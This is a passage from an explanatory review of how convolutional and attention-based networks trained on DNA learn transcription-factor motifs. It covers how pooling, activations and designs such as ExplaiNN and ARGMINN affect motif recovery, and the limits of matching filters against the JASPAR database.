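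Training produces whole motifs in the second case and fragments in the first because of how it adjusts the weights. For one sequence and one of the 12 outputs, the standard method changes each filter weight in proportion to

(*y* − *p*) × ∂*z*/∂*W*(*b*, *j*)

Here *y* is the correct answer (1 if the sequence contains the motif and 0 if it doesn't), *p* is the probability the network gives, and *z* is the output before the network converts it to a probability. The second factor measures how much the output would change if the weight changed slightly.

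Suppose a filter detects only GTG, and the second layer combines it with CAC to recognise the whole motif. The network might give a sequence with the motif a probability of 0.98, so the first factor is 0.02. Adding CAC to the filter might still help a little, but almost no error remains to correct. If heavy pooling prevents the second layer from combining the two parts, the probability might be 0.6 and the first factor 0.4. The correction is then 20 times larger for the same second factor, and training keeps changing the filter until it detects enough of the motif.

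Koo and Eddy describe the corrections as falling to zero once the network can tell the motifs apart. This is an idealisation, since none of the networks classified every sequence correctly. They also inferred the process from the finished filters and did not report how the corrections changed during training. However, they tested several predictions from this explanation about what should happen when the design changes.

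In the most direct test, Koo and Eddy stopped CNN-2's second layer from combining neighbouring positions by reducing the width of its filters from 5 positions to 1. They left the first layer and the pooling unchanged. The share of first-layer filters that matched a planted motif rose from 0.7% to 74.7%, and the AUC barely changed, from 0.966 to 0.969. The first-layer filters had the same width and training data in both networks, so the difference must come from what the second layer could do with their output.

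Pooling over large windows normally loses both position and data. To separate the two effects, Koo and Eddy built a network with overlapping windows of 50 positions, each starting 2 positions after the last, so that the second layer received as many numbers as in CNN-2. Positions were still blurred, because two fragments give the same values whether they are next to each other or far apart. As predicted, 89.3% of the filters matched a planted motif. However, the AUC fell to 0.921, so this design produces readable filters but worsens the predictions.

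The 3-letter filters, which are too short to represent a whole motif, also test the explanation. With pooling over 2 positions, the second layer could assemble motifs from 3-letter pieces, and the network reached an AUC of 0.968. The AUC dropped to 0.648 with pooling over 50 positions, where the second layer could not represent whole motifs either.

Filter width mattered much less than pooling. Even 19-letter filters learned fragments of motifs whenever the second layer could combine them, although researchers often choose wide filters hoping that each will capture a complete motif. When Koo and Eddy used 9-letter filters, 3.3% matched a planted motif with pooling over 4 positions and 98.0% with pooling over 25.

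### Where the whole motifs end up

To test whether whole motifs always appear in the second layer, Koo and Eddy inserted a third convolutional layer into CNN-1 and pooled only after the last of the three.

| Network | Layer | Filters that match any JASPAR motif | Filters that match a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-1 | First | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| CNN-1 | Second | 90.0% | 84.7% |
| With a third layer | First | 14.7% | 0.0% |
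| With a third layer | Second | 19.2% | 0.6% |
| With a third layer | Third | 92.7% | 89.1% |

The second layers of the two networks are nearly the same. Each has 128 filters, and each filter covers 5 positions of the first layer's output, so it can respond to 23 letters of DNA. In CNN-1, the second layer's output goes into a pooling window of 100 positions, so the motifs have to be complete before pooling. In the other network, the output goes into another convolutional layer that can complete the motifs, and almost no second-layer filter holds a planted motif.

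So the layer to search for motifs depends on the network. In these networks, motifs appear in the last layer before heavy pooling, and earlier layers contain mostly fragments. Basset and DeepSEA pool over only 3 or 4 positions after their first layers, so Koo and Eddy would expect typical networks of this kind to have partial motifs there. A designer can also use heavy pooling after the first layer to make that layer readable.

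### The same networks on real DNA

Koo and Eddy repeated the comparison on DNA from living cells. From the data behind DeepSEA, they kept only the sequences where experiments had detected binding by at least one of the same 12 factors. This left about 270,000 sequences for training and 24,000 for testing, each 1,000 letters long. The table below gives AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a network finds the true binding sites without too many false alarms. A relevant motif here is the known motif of one of the 12 factors.

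| Network | Average AUC | Area under precision-recall curve | Filters that match any JASPAR motif | Filters that match a relevant motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-1 | 0.918 | 0.626 | 22.7% | 2.0% |
| CNN-2 | 0.911 | 0.609 | 33.3% | 10.7% |
| CNN-4 | 0.907 | 0.601 | 75.3% | 50.7% |
| CNN-10 | 0.903 | 0.583 | 92.0% | 75.3% |
| CNN-25 | 0.903 | 0.580 | 93.3% | 74.7% |
| CNN-50 | 0.903 | 0.582 | 91.3% | 73.3% |
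| CNN-100 | 0.889 | 0.554 | 87.3% | 74.0% |

Among the networks with 30 first-layer filters, CNN-1 predicts best on both measures but has the lowest first-layer match scores. Its second layer again contains relevant motifs that the first layer lacks, with 62.5% of the filters matching one. These include the motifs of Arid3, SP1 and STAT1, which CNN-25 detected poorly. Choosing between the two networks by first-layer score would therefore favor CNN-25, even though it missed three of the 12 motifs.

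The differences in accuracy are small, but Koo and Eddy give a plausible reason for them. If each filter holds a whole motif, 30 filters can represent at most 30 patterns. If filters hold parts, the next layer can combine the same parts in many ways and represent more patterns. Real DNA contains many patterns besides the 12 motifs, such as variants of a site and the motifs of partner proteins, so this flexibility is more useful there than on the artificial sequences. In line with this, CNN-25 predicted better when Koo and Eddy gave it more first-layer filters. (The match scores they list for these larger networks on real DNA are identical to the ones for artificial DNA, which is probably a copying error, so only the accuracy results are usable.)

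On real DNA, 50.7% of CNN-4's filters matched a relevant motif, compared with 12.7% on artificial DNA. Koo and Eddy don't discuss the difference. Predictions on real DNA may be less accurate, leaving more error to correct, so training continues to improve the filters. The larger training set could also have contributed. Either way, the share of false matches in one experiment is a poor guide to the share in another, so the 72% from the artificial data doesn't imply that 72% of Basset's matches are wrong.

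### The number of filters per motif

When several filters match the same motif, as twelve do for CTCF in Basset, the motif may not be especially important to the network. Koo and Eddy planted the motifs of 12 factors about equally often in their artificial data, and all 12 answers counted equally, but the number of filters per motif still varied.

They attribute this to the starting weights, which make some motifs easier to find than others. Symmetry may also contribute. MAX, one of the 12 factors, has the motif CACGTG, which reads the same on both strands, so one filter can detect it in either orientation. A motif without this symmetry needs two filters, or one that partly matches each orientation.

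Filters for the same motif can also differ slightly. Koo and Eddy found such variants in data where each factor had only one planted matrix, so two versions of a motif aren't enough to show that a protein has two types of binding site. CTCF may well be important for predicting open DNA, but the number of filters that match it isn't enough to show that.

### How far the numbers carry

Koo and Eddy chose a task that is simpler than predicting binding in a cell. A PWM describes each planted motif exactly, so an ordinary PWM search would also do well, as they acknowledge. The order and spacing of the motifs had no effect on the correct answers, but they matter in real regulatory DNA. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) describes a "soft syntax" in which the density, spacing and orientation of motifs, and the other proteins that bind nearby, influence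 what the DNA does. These rules depend on the surrounding sequence and the cell type. We can't tell from Koo and Eddy's results how well the score would work for a filter that has learned part of such a rule.

The networks were also small, with two or three convolutional layers, and Koo and Eddy varied only their design. They mention that the training algorithm and regularisation (methods that discourage a network from fitting noise) may affect what filters learn. The exact percentages therefore apply to these networks and this cutoff. But both errors appeared on a task with only twelve simple patterns and no interactions between them, so the complexity of real DNA can't have caused them.

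### Deeper neurons that mix several motifs

Whole motifs often appear in deeper layers, but comparing the neurons there with JASPAR can still miss them, because a neuron can represent a complete motif and yet produce a matrix that matches nothing in the database. *NeuronMotif* (Wei, Hua and colleagues, 2021) identifies two reasons, both of which involve averaging over sequences that should be kept apart.

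The first reason is that pooling lets a neuron respond to the same motif at several positions. Suppose a second-layer neuron detects TGAC and the pooling before it covers 3 positions. The neuron may then respond equally to the following three stretches, where N is any letter.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif at the first position | T | G | A | C | N | N |
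| Motif one letter later | N | T | G | A | C | N |
| Motif two letters later | N | N | T | G | A | C |
| Information in the average (bits) | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

Each stretch on its own contains 8 bits of information, 2 for each letter of TGAC. If we line up equal numbers of the three and count letters, the resulting matrix contains only about 1.9 bits, spread over six positions. Its logo would look like noise, and Tomtom would be unlikely to match it to anything.

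The problem gets worse with depth, because each pooling step multiplies the number of possible shifts. Basset pools over 3 positions after the first layer and 4 after the second, so a second-layer neuron can mix 3 shifted copies of a motif and a third-layer neuron can mix 12. For DeepSEA, which pools over 4 positions each time, the numbers are 4 and 16.

The second reason is that one neuron can respond to different motifs, which Wei and colleagues call synonymous. Suppose a neuron responds equally to TGAC and its reverse complement, GTCA, which is the same site read on the other strand. The average matrix then gives equal weight to T and G at the first two positions and to A and C at the last two. Sixteen sequences fit this matrix equally well, but the neuron detects only two of them.

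Wei and colleagues looked for such mixtures by taking the most common letter at each position of a neuron's matrix and feeding the resulting sequence into the network. If the matrix described what the neuron detects, this sequence should activate the neuron strongly. For many neurons in Basset's third layer, the sequence produced a negative value before the ReLU, so the neuron would not have responded. This check is useful for any matrix and doesn't require a database of known motifs.

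The NeuronMotif algorithm tries to undo the mixing of shifted copies. It first generates sequences that activate a neuron, by repeatedly altering them and keeping those that activate it most strongly. It then goes backwards through the network. At each pooling layer, it sorts the sequences by the pattern of activations entering that layer, into as many groups as the pooling window has positions. By the first layer, the motif should be at the same position in all the sequences of a group, and the algorithm computes one matrix per group. It gives more weight to sequences with higher activations, whereas the usual procedure counts every sequence above a threshold equally.

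One neuron therefore gets many matrices. Wei and colleagues also trained networks with ten convolutional layers, and the NeuronMotif project page lists up to 16 matrices per neuron in the ninth layer and up to 256 in the tenth. The number is higher in the tenth layer to allow for two motifs separated by a flexible gap, each with 16 possible shifts. A score that assigns one matrix to each neuron would be of little use for these layers.

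Some neurons never activate, so they can't match a motif and have no effect on the predictions, but a motif-recovery score still counts them as failures. Wei and colleagues found no sequence that activated any of 150 of the 480 neurons in DeepSEA's second layer, or any of 120 of the 960 in its third. If 150 of a layer's 480 neurons never activate, the layer can score at most 69%, however well the other neurons have learned their motifs.

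After separating the shifted copies, Wei and colleagues found JASPAR matches for neurons that had matched almost nothing with older methods. For example, one neuron in Basset's third layer yielded matrices that matched the CTCF and CEBPB motifs. The deepest convolutional layer gave more and closer matches than the early layers, which fits Koo and Eddy's finding that whole motifs can appear late in a network. Wei and colleagues compiled a dictionary of 9,056 motifs from the tenth layer of one network, and 7,974 of them matched a JASPAR entry with a q-value below 0.01.

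However, these are any-match scores, and Koo and Eddy's experiment gives us reason to distrust them. A strict q-value limits chance matches, but it doesn't ensure the matched motif is the one the network learned. Wei and colleagues also call the 1,082 unmatched entries novel motifs, although some could be mixtures that the algorithm failed to separate. Planted motifs would help settle both questions, because the correct matrix for each would be known.

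Their best evidence comes from a separate type of experiment, in which an enzyme cuts DNA wherever it can reach. Bound proteins shield the DNA from the enzyme, so binding sites show up as dips in the number of cuts. Wei and colleagues took a tenth-layer neuron whose matrices matched CTCF and a second complex, DDIT3::CEBPA, and averaged the cuts around the 3,000 test sequences that activated it most. In all five of the tissues and cell types they examined, two dips lined up with the positions of the motifs. This is good evidence that proteins bind where the neuron responds, but weaker evidence that they are the proteins JASPAR names, since other proteins could leave similar dips.

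## Networks designed so that one unit holds one motif

If training tends to spread motifs over several filters, one response is to design networks that prevent this. Koo and Eddy did so with heavy pooling. Other researchers have since changed the function that follows the filters, the connections between filters, or the error that training reduces. *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), a review of methods in genomics, classifies such designs separately from methods that look for the important features of the input. These networks usually score much higher on motif recovery than ordinary ones, often with little or no loss of accuracy, although a higher score doesn't always mean that we understand more.

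### Exponential activations

The simplest change is to replace the ReLU after the first layer with an exponential function, so that a filter whose weighted sum is *s* has an activation of e^*s*. Koo and Ploenzke (2021) proposed this in *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations* and kept the ReLU in all later layers. The table shows the effect on the four-letter matrix from the twelve invented binding sites.

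| Stretch of DNA | Weighted sum | Share of maximum with ReLU | Share of maximum with exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGAC | 6.1 | 100% | 100% |
| TGCC | 5.1 | 84% | 37% |
| TGGC or TGTC | 4.1 | 67% | 14% |
| TCAC | 2.4 | 39% | 2% |

With a ReLU, a stretch of DNA with a mismatch at a strict position still produces a sizeable activation. Koo and Ploenzke argue that an ordinary network can tolerate this noise because its deeper layers learn to correct for it. An exponential makes the noise far larger, and deeper layers with ReLUs cannot easily cancel it. Training therefore has to suppress the filter's own response to background DNA, which favours filters that respond strongly to a few specific patterns.

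Koo and Eddy's artificial sequences contain 12 planted motifs. Networks with small pooling windows would normally learn fragments of these motifs, but with exponential activations, 94% of the first-layer filters in a two-layer network and 95% in a four-layer network matched a planted motif. With a ReLU, the same networks recovered almost no planted motifs, although their accuracy was about the same.

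The gains on DNA from living cells were smaller but still large. In the four-layer network, the share of filters that matched any JASPAR motif rose from 26% to 86%, and the share that matched a relevant motif rose from 1% to 58%. Many of the other matches were to factors such as GATA1 and CTCF and are unlikely to be chance, because they appeared in all ten training runs. In a version of Basset, the share of filters that matched any motif rose from 37% to 62%, while the area under the precision-recall curve barely changed, from 0.486 with the ReLU to 0.489 with the exponential.

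This comparison may favor the exponential network. Koo and Ploenzke drew each filter's matrix from the stretches that reached half of its maximum activation. For the invented filter in the table, that rule keeps TGAC, TGCC, TGGC and TGTC with a ReLU but only TGAC with an exponential. The exponential network's matrices could therefore be sharper simply because the rule is stricter for it. However, raising the threshold only slightly raised the ReLU network's score and lowered the exponential network's, so the rule probably doesn't explain such large gaps.

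Koo and Ploenzke also tried to find out which property of the exponential matters. Reshaping other functions to resemble it for inputs between −4 and 4 raised their scores to a similar level. Giving a ReLU a slope of 400 did not help, so large activations alone aren't enough. They suspect that the function has to stay near zero for weak inputs and then rise sharply.

### Networks with attention layers

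Many genomic networks place attention layers on top of convolutional ones to learn how motifs interact. In *Designing Interpretable Convolution-Based Hybrid Networks for Genomics*, Ghotra, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested whether heavy pooling and exponential activations also produce readable filters in these hybrids. They combined three types of early layers with several attention modules, the largest with four transformer layers, and trained the resulting networks on sequences containing the same 12 planted motifs.

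They measured a true positive rate, the share of filters that matched a planted motif, and a false positive rate, the share that matched some other JASPAR motif but no planted one. They plotted both rates but did not list exact values. In hybrids that pooled over 4 positions after the first layer, the exponential gave a substantially higher true positive rate than the ReLU. In hybrids that pooled over 24 positions, the filters learned the motifs with either function, and the ReLU did slightly better. The false positive rate hardly changed, so most of the improvement came from filters that would otherwise have matched nothing.

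Ghotra and colleagues trained each design ten times but kept only the three most accurate runs, because the deepest transformers sometimes failed to train. Their results therefore don't show how readable the filters are in a typical run.

Their experiment also affects how we should read attention. Researchers often take strong attention between two filters as a sign that two motifs interact. But if the filters hold fragments, the attention layers may just be joining two halves of one motif. We can infer interactions between motifs from attention between filters only if we know that the filters hold whole motifs.

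### ExplaiNN

ExplaiNN goes further by keeping the filters apart all the way to the output. Each of its units is a small network with a single 19-letter filter, an exponential activation, pooling over 7 positions, and two fully connected layers that reduce the result to one number. The prediction for outcome *k* is a weighted sum of these numbers:

output(*k*) = *c*(*k*) + Σᵢ *w*(*i*, *k*) · *u*(*i*)

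Here *u*(*i*) is the number from unit *i*, *w*(*i*, *k*) is its weight for outcome *k*, and *c*(*k*) is a constant. For any sequence, the product *w*(*i*, *k*) · *u*(*i*) is exactly what unit *i* contributed to the prediction.

ExplaiNN was trained to predict where 50 transcription factors bind in open DNA. Its accuracy stopped improving at about 100 units. At that size, it was more accurate than an ordinary network with three convolutional layers and almost as accurate as DanQ. Together, the 50 factors have 33 distinct types of motif. ExplaiNN's filters recovered 19 of these with 100 units and 21 with 300.

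DanQ's filters also recovered 19, although DanQ was not designed to have readable filters. One likely reason is that it pools over 13 positions after its first layer, which was enough in Koo and Eddy's experiments to force whole motifs into single filters. ExplaiNN's main advantage here is therefore in showing what each motif contributes rather than in finding more motifs. For example, several of its units matched the CTCF motif but had negative weights for predicting CTCF binding, and their contributions were negligible. A motif-recovery score would still count these units as successes.

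The cost of this design is that the network can only add up evidence from different motifs. Suppose a protein binds if a sequence contains motifs A and B, or C and D, but not if it contains any other pair. If each unit detects one motif, then

output(A, B) + output(C, D) = output(A, C) + output(B, D)

because on both sides each motif is present in one sequence and absent from the other. A correct network would need both outputs on the left to be above the threshold for binding and both on the right to be below it, but then the two sums couldn't be equal. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* gives a proof along these lines.

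This limitation affects some real tasks. For gene-activating DNA in fruit flies, ExplaiNN's predictions had correlations of 0.61 and 0.71 with the measured activity of two classes of sequence. DeepSTARR, a network with four convolutional layers, reached 0.68 and 0.74. When one motif was moved past another in random DNA, DeepSTARR's output rose when the two were close together, while ExplaiNN responded no differently than it did to an arbitrary five-letter string. ExplaiNN could learn how the distance between two copies of the same motif matters, because a single unit detects both copies.

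On other tasks the loss was small. For open DNA in 81 types of immune cell, ExplaiNN's average correlation was within 1–2% of that of AI-TAC, a network built for those data, although AI-TAC predicted more sequences well. ExplaiNN's designers suggest that interactions between different motifs may be rare in these data, or so specific to individual stretches of DNA that no network can learn them from the whole genome. Leaving out these interactions may also stop the network from fitting noise.

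### ARGMINN

ARGMINN, the network that *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* introduces, is an attempt to keep one motif per filter while allowing motifs to interact. Its designers, at the biotechnology company Genentech, added two penalties to the error that training reduces:

loss = prediction error + λ₁ · overlap + λ₂ · (sum of the absolute filter weights)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. To calculate the overlap, the training program finds the most active filter at each position. If a second active filter covers some of the same letters, the penalty is the second filter's activation multiplied by the size of both filters' weights over the shared stretch. Two filters that both hold CACGTG therefore incur a penalty whenever that motif occurs, and training pushes one of them toward a different pattern.

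However, the penalty is better at preventing duplicate filters than split motifs. A filter for CAC and a filter for GTG can avoid the penalty because they can cover neighbouring letters instead of the same ones. The designers acknowledge that two filters may still split a long motif in half.

The filters feed into attention layers that learn the arrangement of the motifs. In an ordinary transformer, each layer works on the output of the previous one. In ARGMINN, every attention layer attends to the original filter activations, so a high attention score points to a particular position, and the filters active there show which motif it is. Each additional layer lets the network use one more motif. The designers prove that a suitable ARGMINN network exists for any arrangement that first-order logic can describe, such as "A occurs before B", but not that training will find it.

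On six artificial datasets, ARGMINN recovered every planted motif exactly once and learned no other patterns. The ordinary network had 22 patterns that matched no planted motif, and ExplaiNN had 13. The differences were smaller on five real datasets. The designers considered 18 motifs relevant, counting each dataset separately. ARGMINN found 17 of them, ExplaiNN 15 and the ordinary network 11. ARGMINN also had 9 patterns that matched no relevant motif, compared with 12 for each of the others.

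ARGMINN was the most accurate of the three on all six artificial datasets, but not on any of the real ones. The table gives the share of sequences that each network classified correctly.

| Dataset | ARGMINN | Ordinary network | ExplaiNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST binding (artificial) | 88.3% | 77.1% | 85.6% |
| CTCF binding | 76.9% | 77.5% | 78.2% |
| FOXA binding | 72.8% | 73.4% | 73.0% |
| Open DNA, HepG2 cells | 73.0% | 73.0% | 74.1% |
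| Open DNA, HL-60 cells | 75.3% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| Open DNA, K562 cells | 76.2% | 76.8% | 77.4% |

The motif of the protein REST has two halves. In the artificial dataset in the table, the negative sequences contain at most one half, so adding up the evidence works fairly well. In a harder version, the halves also had to be in the right order and orientation, and ExplaiNN's accuracy was only 73.4%, compared with 90.9% for ARGMINN. But ARGMINN's greater expressive power had no visible benefit on real DNA, where ExplaiNN did better on every dataset in the table, though by at most 1.6 percentage points. Either interactions between motifs matter little for these predictions, or ARGMINN didn't learn them well enough to benefit. Nagai and colleagues also warn that uneven tuning can distort comparisons between designs.

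ARGMINN's attention scores also worked less well on real data. On artificial data, at least 91% of the motif copies they pointed to were ones the designers had planted. On four real datasets, only 19% to 33% matched traces of bound proteins, which the designers used as the correct answer. This test is imperfect because not every bound protein leaves a clear trace, but a standard program that scanned the DNA for ARGMINN's own motifs was more precise on all four datasets. The motifs from the filters seem more dependable than the attention scores meant to show where the network used them.

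### Class selectivity in vision networks

Vision researchers have tested more directly whether networks need units that are easy to read. Many neurons in image classifiers are class-selective, which means that they respond mainly to one type of image, such as cats. In work that Meta AI (2020) summarised in a blog post, Leavitt and Morcos added this selectivity to the error that training reduces. In simplified form:

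loss = classification error − α · selectivity

A positive α makes training favour neurons that respond to a single class, and a negative α discourages them. Reducing selectivity had little effect on accuracy and sometimes improved it, whereas increasing selectivity significantly reduced accuracy. Networks with less selective neurons also performed better on blurred and noisy images, but they were more vulnerable to images deliberately altered to fool them.

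Leavitt and Morcos showed that cat neurons aren't necessary in general, since a network can recognise cats just as well without them. They concluded that we shouldn't try to understand networks by studying such neurons. This goes a little too far, because a particular network that has cat neurons may still rely on them.

The first half of their result fits Koo and Eddy's findings. The second half, that readable units reduce accuracy, doesn't transfer as easily to genomics. A cat neuron represents one of the network's possible outputs, while a motif filter represents a piece of evidence. Pushing neurons in early layers to favour one class may stop them from detecting features that several classes share, such as fur. A filter with a complete motif can still contribute to every prediction that depends on that motif. Koo and Ploenzke's exponential networks had no such loss.

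Deliberate attacks give similar results in both fields. The ARGMINN paper describes attacks on an ordinary network trained to detect the motif of a protein called SPI1. Sequences that had no SPI1 motif but contained short strings that activated the network's filters reduced its accuracy from 88% to 55%. Sequences that hid real motifs among strings that suppressed the filters reduced it to 48%. The paper argues that such sequences are hard to build for ARGMINN because its filters respond to the motif itself. This is a better reason to want whole-motif filters than the score alone, because it concerns what the network does with new sequences.

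### When the score becomes the target

We learn very little about other networks by studying ones designed to raise the score. Koo and Ploenzke's four-layer networks had similar accuracy with 1% and with 58% of their filters matching relevant motifs. Studying the high-scoring network doesn't show us how the low-scoring one represents the patterns it has learned, because the two may reach similar predictions in different ways. A researcher therefore can't understand an existing network by training a more readable one.

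The score also loses value as evidence when researchers design networks to raise it. In an extreme case, ExplaiNN's designers set each filter to a JASPAR motif before training and kept it fixed. Such a network has a nearly perfect any-match score by construction. Yet even with 1,492 units, it predicted open DNA in immune cells much worse than a 300-unit ExplaiNN network that learned its own filters. When the designers let the preset filters change during training, the network regained most of the lost accuracy, and more than 35% of the filters stopped matching their original motifs. One filter began as the motif of TFAP2C and ended up resembling that of EBF1, a factor that maintains the identity of B cells.

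The filters that still matched their starting motifs are weak evidence that the network needed those motifs, because the matches were there before training. Heavy pooling, exponential activations and ARGMINN's penalty favour complete or distinct patterns in the filters but don't specify which ones, so a match in these networks is still good evidence that training found the motif in the data. However, we can no longer use the score to decide which network has learned more biology. Adding ARGMINN's penalty to an ordinary network also produced filters with clean motifs, so a comparison between networks with and without the penalty may mostly measure the effect of the penalty.

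A related problem arises if researchers try several designs on real DNA and publish the one with the highest score. The score is then partly a result of that selection, which also favours designs that recover motifs already in the database.

A fairer test of these designs is whether they improve something other than the match score. Ghotra and colleagues calculated attribution scores, which estimate how much each letter contributed to a prediction, for sequences with planted motifs. In the hybrids with small pooling windows, exponential activations made these scores identify the planted motifs more reliably and improved accuracy. Neither improvement depends on the match score, so together they are stronger evidence that the filters had improved, at least on artificial data.

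The designers' best answer to these criticisms is that they are building tools for finding motifs. A biologist who wants to know which patterns a protein binds doesn't need to understand some other network, as long as the readable one finds real patterns. ExplaiNN's designers compared it with STREME, a conventional motif discovery program. The two programs' motifs performed similarly overall, although STREME's were better when there was little data. With 50,000 or more sequences, ExplaiNN was over 100 times faster. Its designers have also used it to study two disease-related mutations in the transcription factor IRF4. *Improving the performance of supervised deep learning for regulatory genomics* tests a new training method on three networks, including ExplaiNN.

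ARGMINN's designers created new DNA sequences by inserting the motifs the network had learned into inactive sequences, following its learned spacing rules. Borzoi, a separately trained network, predicted that the new sequences would be about as open as natural ones that experiments had found to be open. This shows that the rules aren't peculiar to ARGMINN, although both networks could share a mistake that only a laboratory experiment would reveal.

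The answer is convincing when the readable network predicts as well as the alternatives. When it doesn't, we need to know what it has missed. The ARGMINN paper attributes the network's lower accuracy on real data to signals that help prediction but not understanding, such as the overall share of G and C letters and exceptionally rare motifs. The share of G and C letters may well be a distraction, but rare motifs are biologically meaningful, and a researcher looking for new motifs would want to find them.

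These designs also don't yet work for every task. ExplaiNN can't handle the very long sequences that some newer networks take as input. Nagai and colleagues (2026) still give large pooling windows and highly nonlinear activations as their examples of how to obtain stable motifs in filters. They say that attention maps for single sequences are often noisy, and point to GLIFAC, which combines the maps from many sequences to find motifs that the network repeatedly links. They also consider building biological mechanisms into a network, but think this approach is limited because biologists don't yet know enough about the mechanisms.

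## When the list of known motifs is not the true structure

If we treat a low motif-recovery score as a sign that a network is hard to interpret, we assume that the list of known motifs is complete, that its entries are the right units of biology, and that any network that has learned the biology will divide it into those same units, with one neuron for each. In Koo and Eddy's artificial data, the list was complete and its entries were exact, but many networks still divided the motifs differently. On real DNA, all three assumptions can fail.

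### How much is missing from the list

*JASPAR 2026* (Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition of the JASPAR motif database. Its main collection has 2,633 motifs, 12% more than in 2024, and 1,019 of them come from vertebrates. Curators add a motif to this collection only if they find independent support for it in the literature. A separate collection holds another 1,231 motifs that look sound but lack such support, so a researcher who searches only the main collection will get no match for them. The main collection also has no motifs from bacteria.

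The list of known motifs for human proteins is becoming more complete. In 2018, a survey estimated that more than a quarter of about 1,600 human transcription factors had no established motif. *An expanded codebook of human transcription factor DNA-binding specificity* (Jolma, Laverty and colleagues, 2026) tested 332 of the poorly understood ones, using up to five types of experiment. It accepted a motif only if at least two types of experiment gave similar results that predicted each other's data. It found motifs for 177. Together with recent results from other groups, 1,421 human factors now have a motif and 175 don't. Jolma and colleagues think 83 of the 175 are probably not transcription factors, which would leave about 6% of the real ones without a motif.

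Of the 613 groups of similar motifs, 15% contained only motifs from the new experiments. A few years ago, a network that had learned one of these would have received no credit for it. But gaps of this size can't explain most of the unmatched filters in published networks. In Basset, 55% of filters had no match. If the filters had learned human motifs roughly evenly, we would expect missing entries to leave about 15% of them unmatched. This is a rough estimate, since the missing motifs could be unusually important for open DNA, but fragments of known motifs seem a more likely explanation for most of the other unmatched filters.

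The list is much less complete for factors that bind in pairs. A pair can have its own motif, with a particular spacing between the two halves. Most of the motifs that JASPAR's curators recently added to the unsupported collection are pair motifs, and the curators could confirm only a few of these from other work. Some factors may bind only to DNA that carries a chemical mark, or only alongside a partner that was absent from the experiment.

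A longer list of motifs can lower the score, because E-values grow with the size of the database. Moving from the 2024 edition of JASPAR to the 2026 edition raises each E-value by about 12% if the p-value stays the same. A match with an E-value of 0.09 would then have one of 0.101 and no longer meet Koo and Eddy's cutoff of 0.1, even though the filter and the motif are the same.

### What an unmatched unit can be

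The score counts every unmatched filter as a failure, whether it holds noise, part of a motif or a motif that nobody has catalogued. If two networks each have 100 filters and 60 of them match known motifs, both score 60%, even if the other 40 are noise in the first network and new motifs in the second. A biologist would find the second network much more useful.

A filter can also learn a real pattern in the data that comes from the experiment rather than the cell. Jolma and colleagues compiled a list of such artefacts. In one type of experiment, the sequence ACGACG kept appearing, probably because it matches a fixed stretch of DNA that the method places next to every test sequence. In others, the motif of YY1, a protein abundant in the cells they used, turned up when they were testing different proteins. A network trained on these data could learn both patterns, because both help to predict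 the measurements. The ACGACG filter would match no known motif and might look like a discovery, while the YY1 filter would match perfectly and count as a success, even though YY1 wasn't the protein under study.

Jolma and colleagues' rule for motifs would also help with filters. If networks trained on two different types of experiment learn the same unmatched pattern, it is unlikely to be noise or an artefact of one method. It could still be a fragment, so the researcher would need to check whether the network's response grows when more letters surround the pattern.

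Another way to fill the gaps is to add motifs that networks have found. JASPAR now has a collection of these, based on 1,259 networks, each trained on one experiment that measured where a human protein binds. The curators extracted the patterns from attribution scores instead of filters, and ended up with 353 patterns for 240 factors. However, they kept only patterns supported by test-tube experiments, and Ovek Baydar and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the networks' motifs by matching them with existing matrices. This is a sensible way to exclude artefacts, but it also excludes any real motif that has no precedent.

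### Near-identical motifs

Even a complete list may not use the right units. Related proteins often have almost the same motif, so JASPAR's curators also publish summary motifs for groups of similar entries, which reduce the 1,019 vertebrate motifs to 233. A network that learned one widely shared motif could therefore get credit for one motif or for several, depending on which list the researcher uses.

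Small differences between motifs can still matter. *Transcription factor specificity limits the number of DNA-binding motifs* gives the example of two ten-letter motifs that differ only at the last position, where one allows A or C and the other allows G or T. No sequence fits both, so two proteins with these preferences would never compete for a perfect site.

If a filter has learned the first motif exactly, Tomtom would very likely match it to both motifs. Nine of the filter's columns score 0 against the second motif, which is the best possible score, and the one column that differs scores −1, which has little influence on the result.

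### What a PWM leaves out

A PWM treats each position as independent. Suppose a protein accepts CA or TG at two neighbouring positions but not CG or TA. Its matrix would have equal shares of C and T in one column and of A and G in the next, so it would give all four pairs the same score. A first-layer filter has the same limitation. Nagai and colleagues note that deeper layers can capture such dependencies and the effects of flanking sequence. If a network has learned them, a database of PWMs has no entry that represents them.

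Even a good match can miss what a filter has learned about flanking sequence, because Tomtom ignores anything beyond the end of the database entry. Flanking sequence strongly affected Basset's predictions for AP-1. *JASPAR 2024* also removed weakly informative positions from the edges of motifs, so some entries are shorter than they used to be.

The problem is worst for the C2H2 zinc fingers, the largest class of human transcription factors. These proteins consist largely of a row of small units called fingers that each contact about three letters of DNA. A typical human C2H2 protein has 11 fingers and could in theory contact 33 letters. In *GHT-SELEX demonstrates unexpectedly high intrinsic sequence specificity and complex DNA binding*, Jolma, Hernandez-Corchado and colleagues (2026) mixed purified proteins with fragments of the human genome, sequenced the fragments that stuck to them, and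 worked out which fingers each protein probably used at each site. The table shows the results for 86 proteins, some of which belong in several rows or in none.

| How the protein binds | Proteins | What a single PWM tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same fingers bind at every site | 30 | Little |
| A core group binds everywhere, and extra fingers bind at some sites | 24 | The extra letters at those sites |
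| Different runs of neighbouring fingers bind at different sites | 14 | Much of the range of sites |
| Separate groups of fingers bind separate types of site | 32 | The difference between the types |

The protein ZNF775, for example, has two types of site. Both begin with GNWGAA, where N is any letter and W is A or T, but one continues with TTT and the other with GCA. If we average the two types into one PWM, each of the last three positions allows two letters, which makes eight possible endings, though only two are real. A network with a separate filter for each type would describe the protein better than the database does.

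CTCF also belongs to this class. Its fingers 4 to 7 bind at every site, and other fingers also bind at some sites. Some of Basset's twelve CTCF filters may therefore reflect real variation in how the protein binds, although Koo and Eddy's networks also learned variants of motifs that had only one version.

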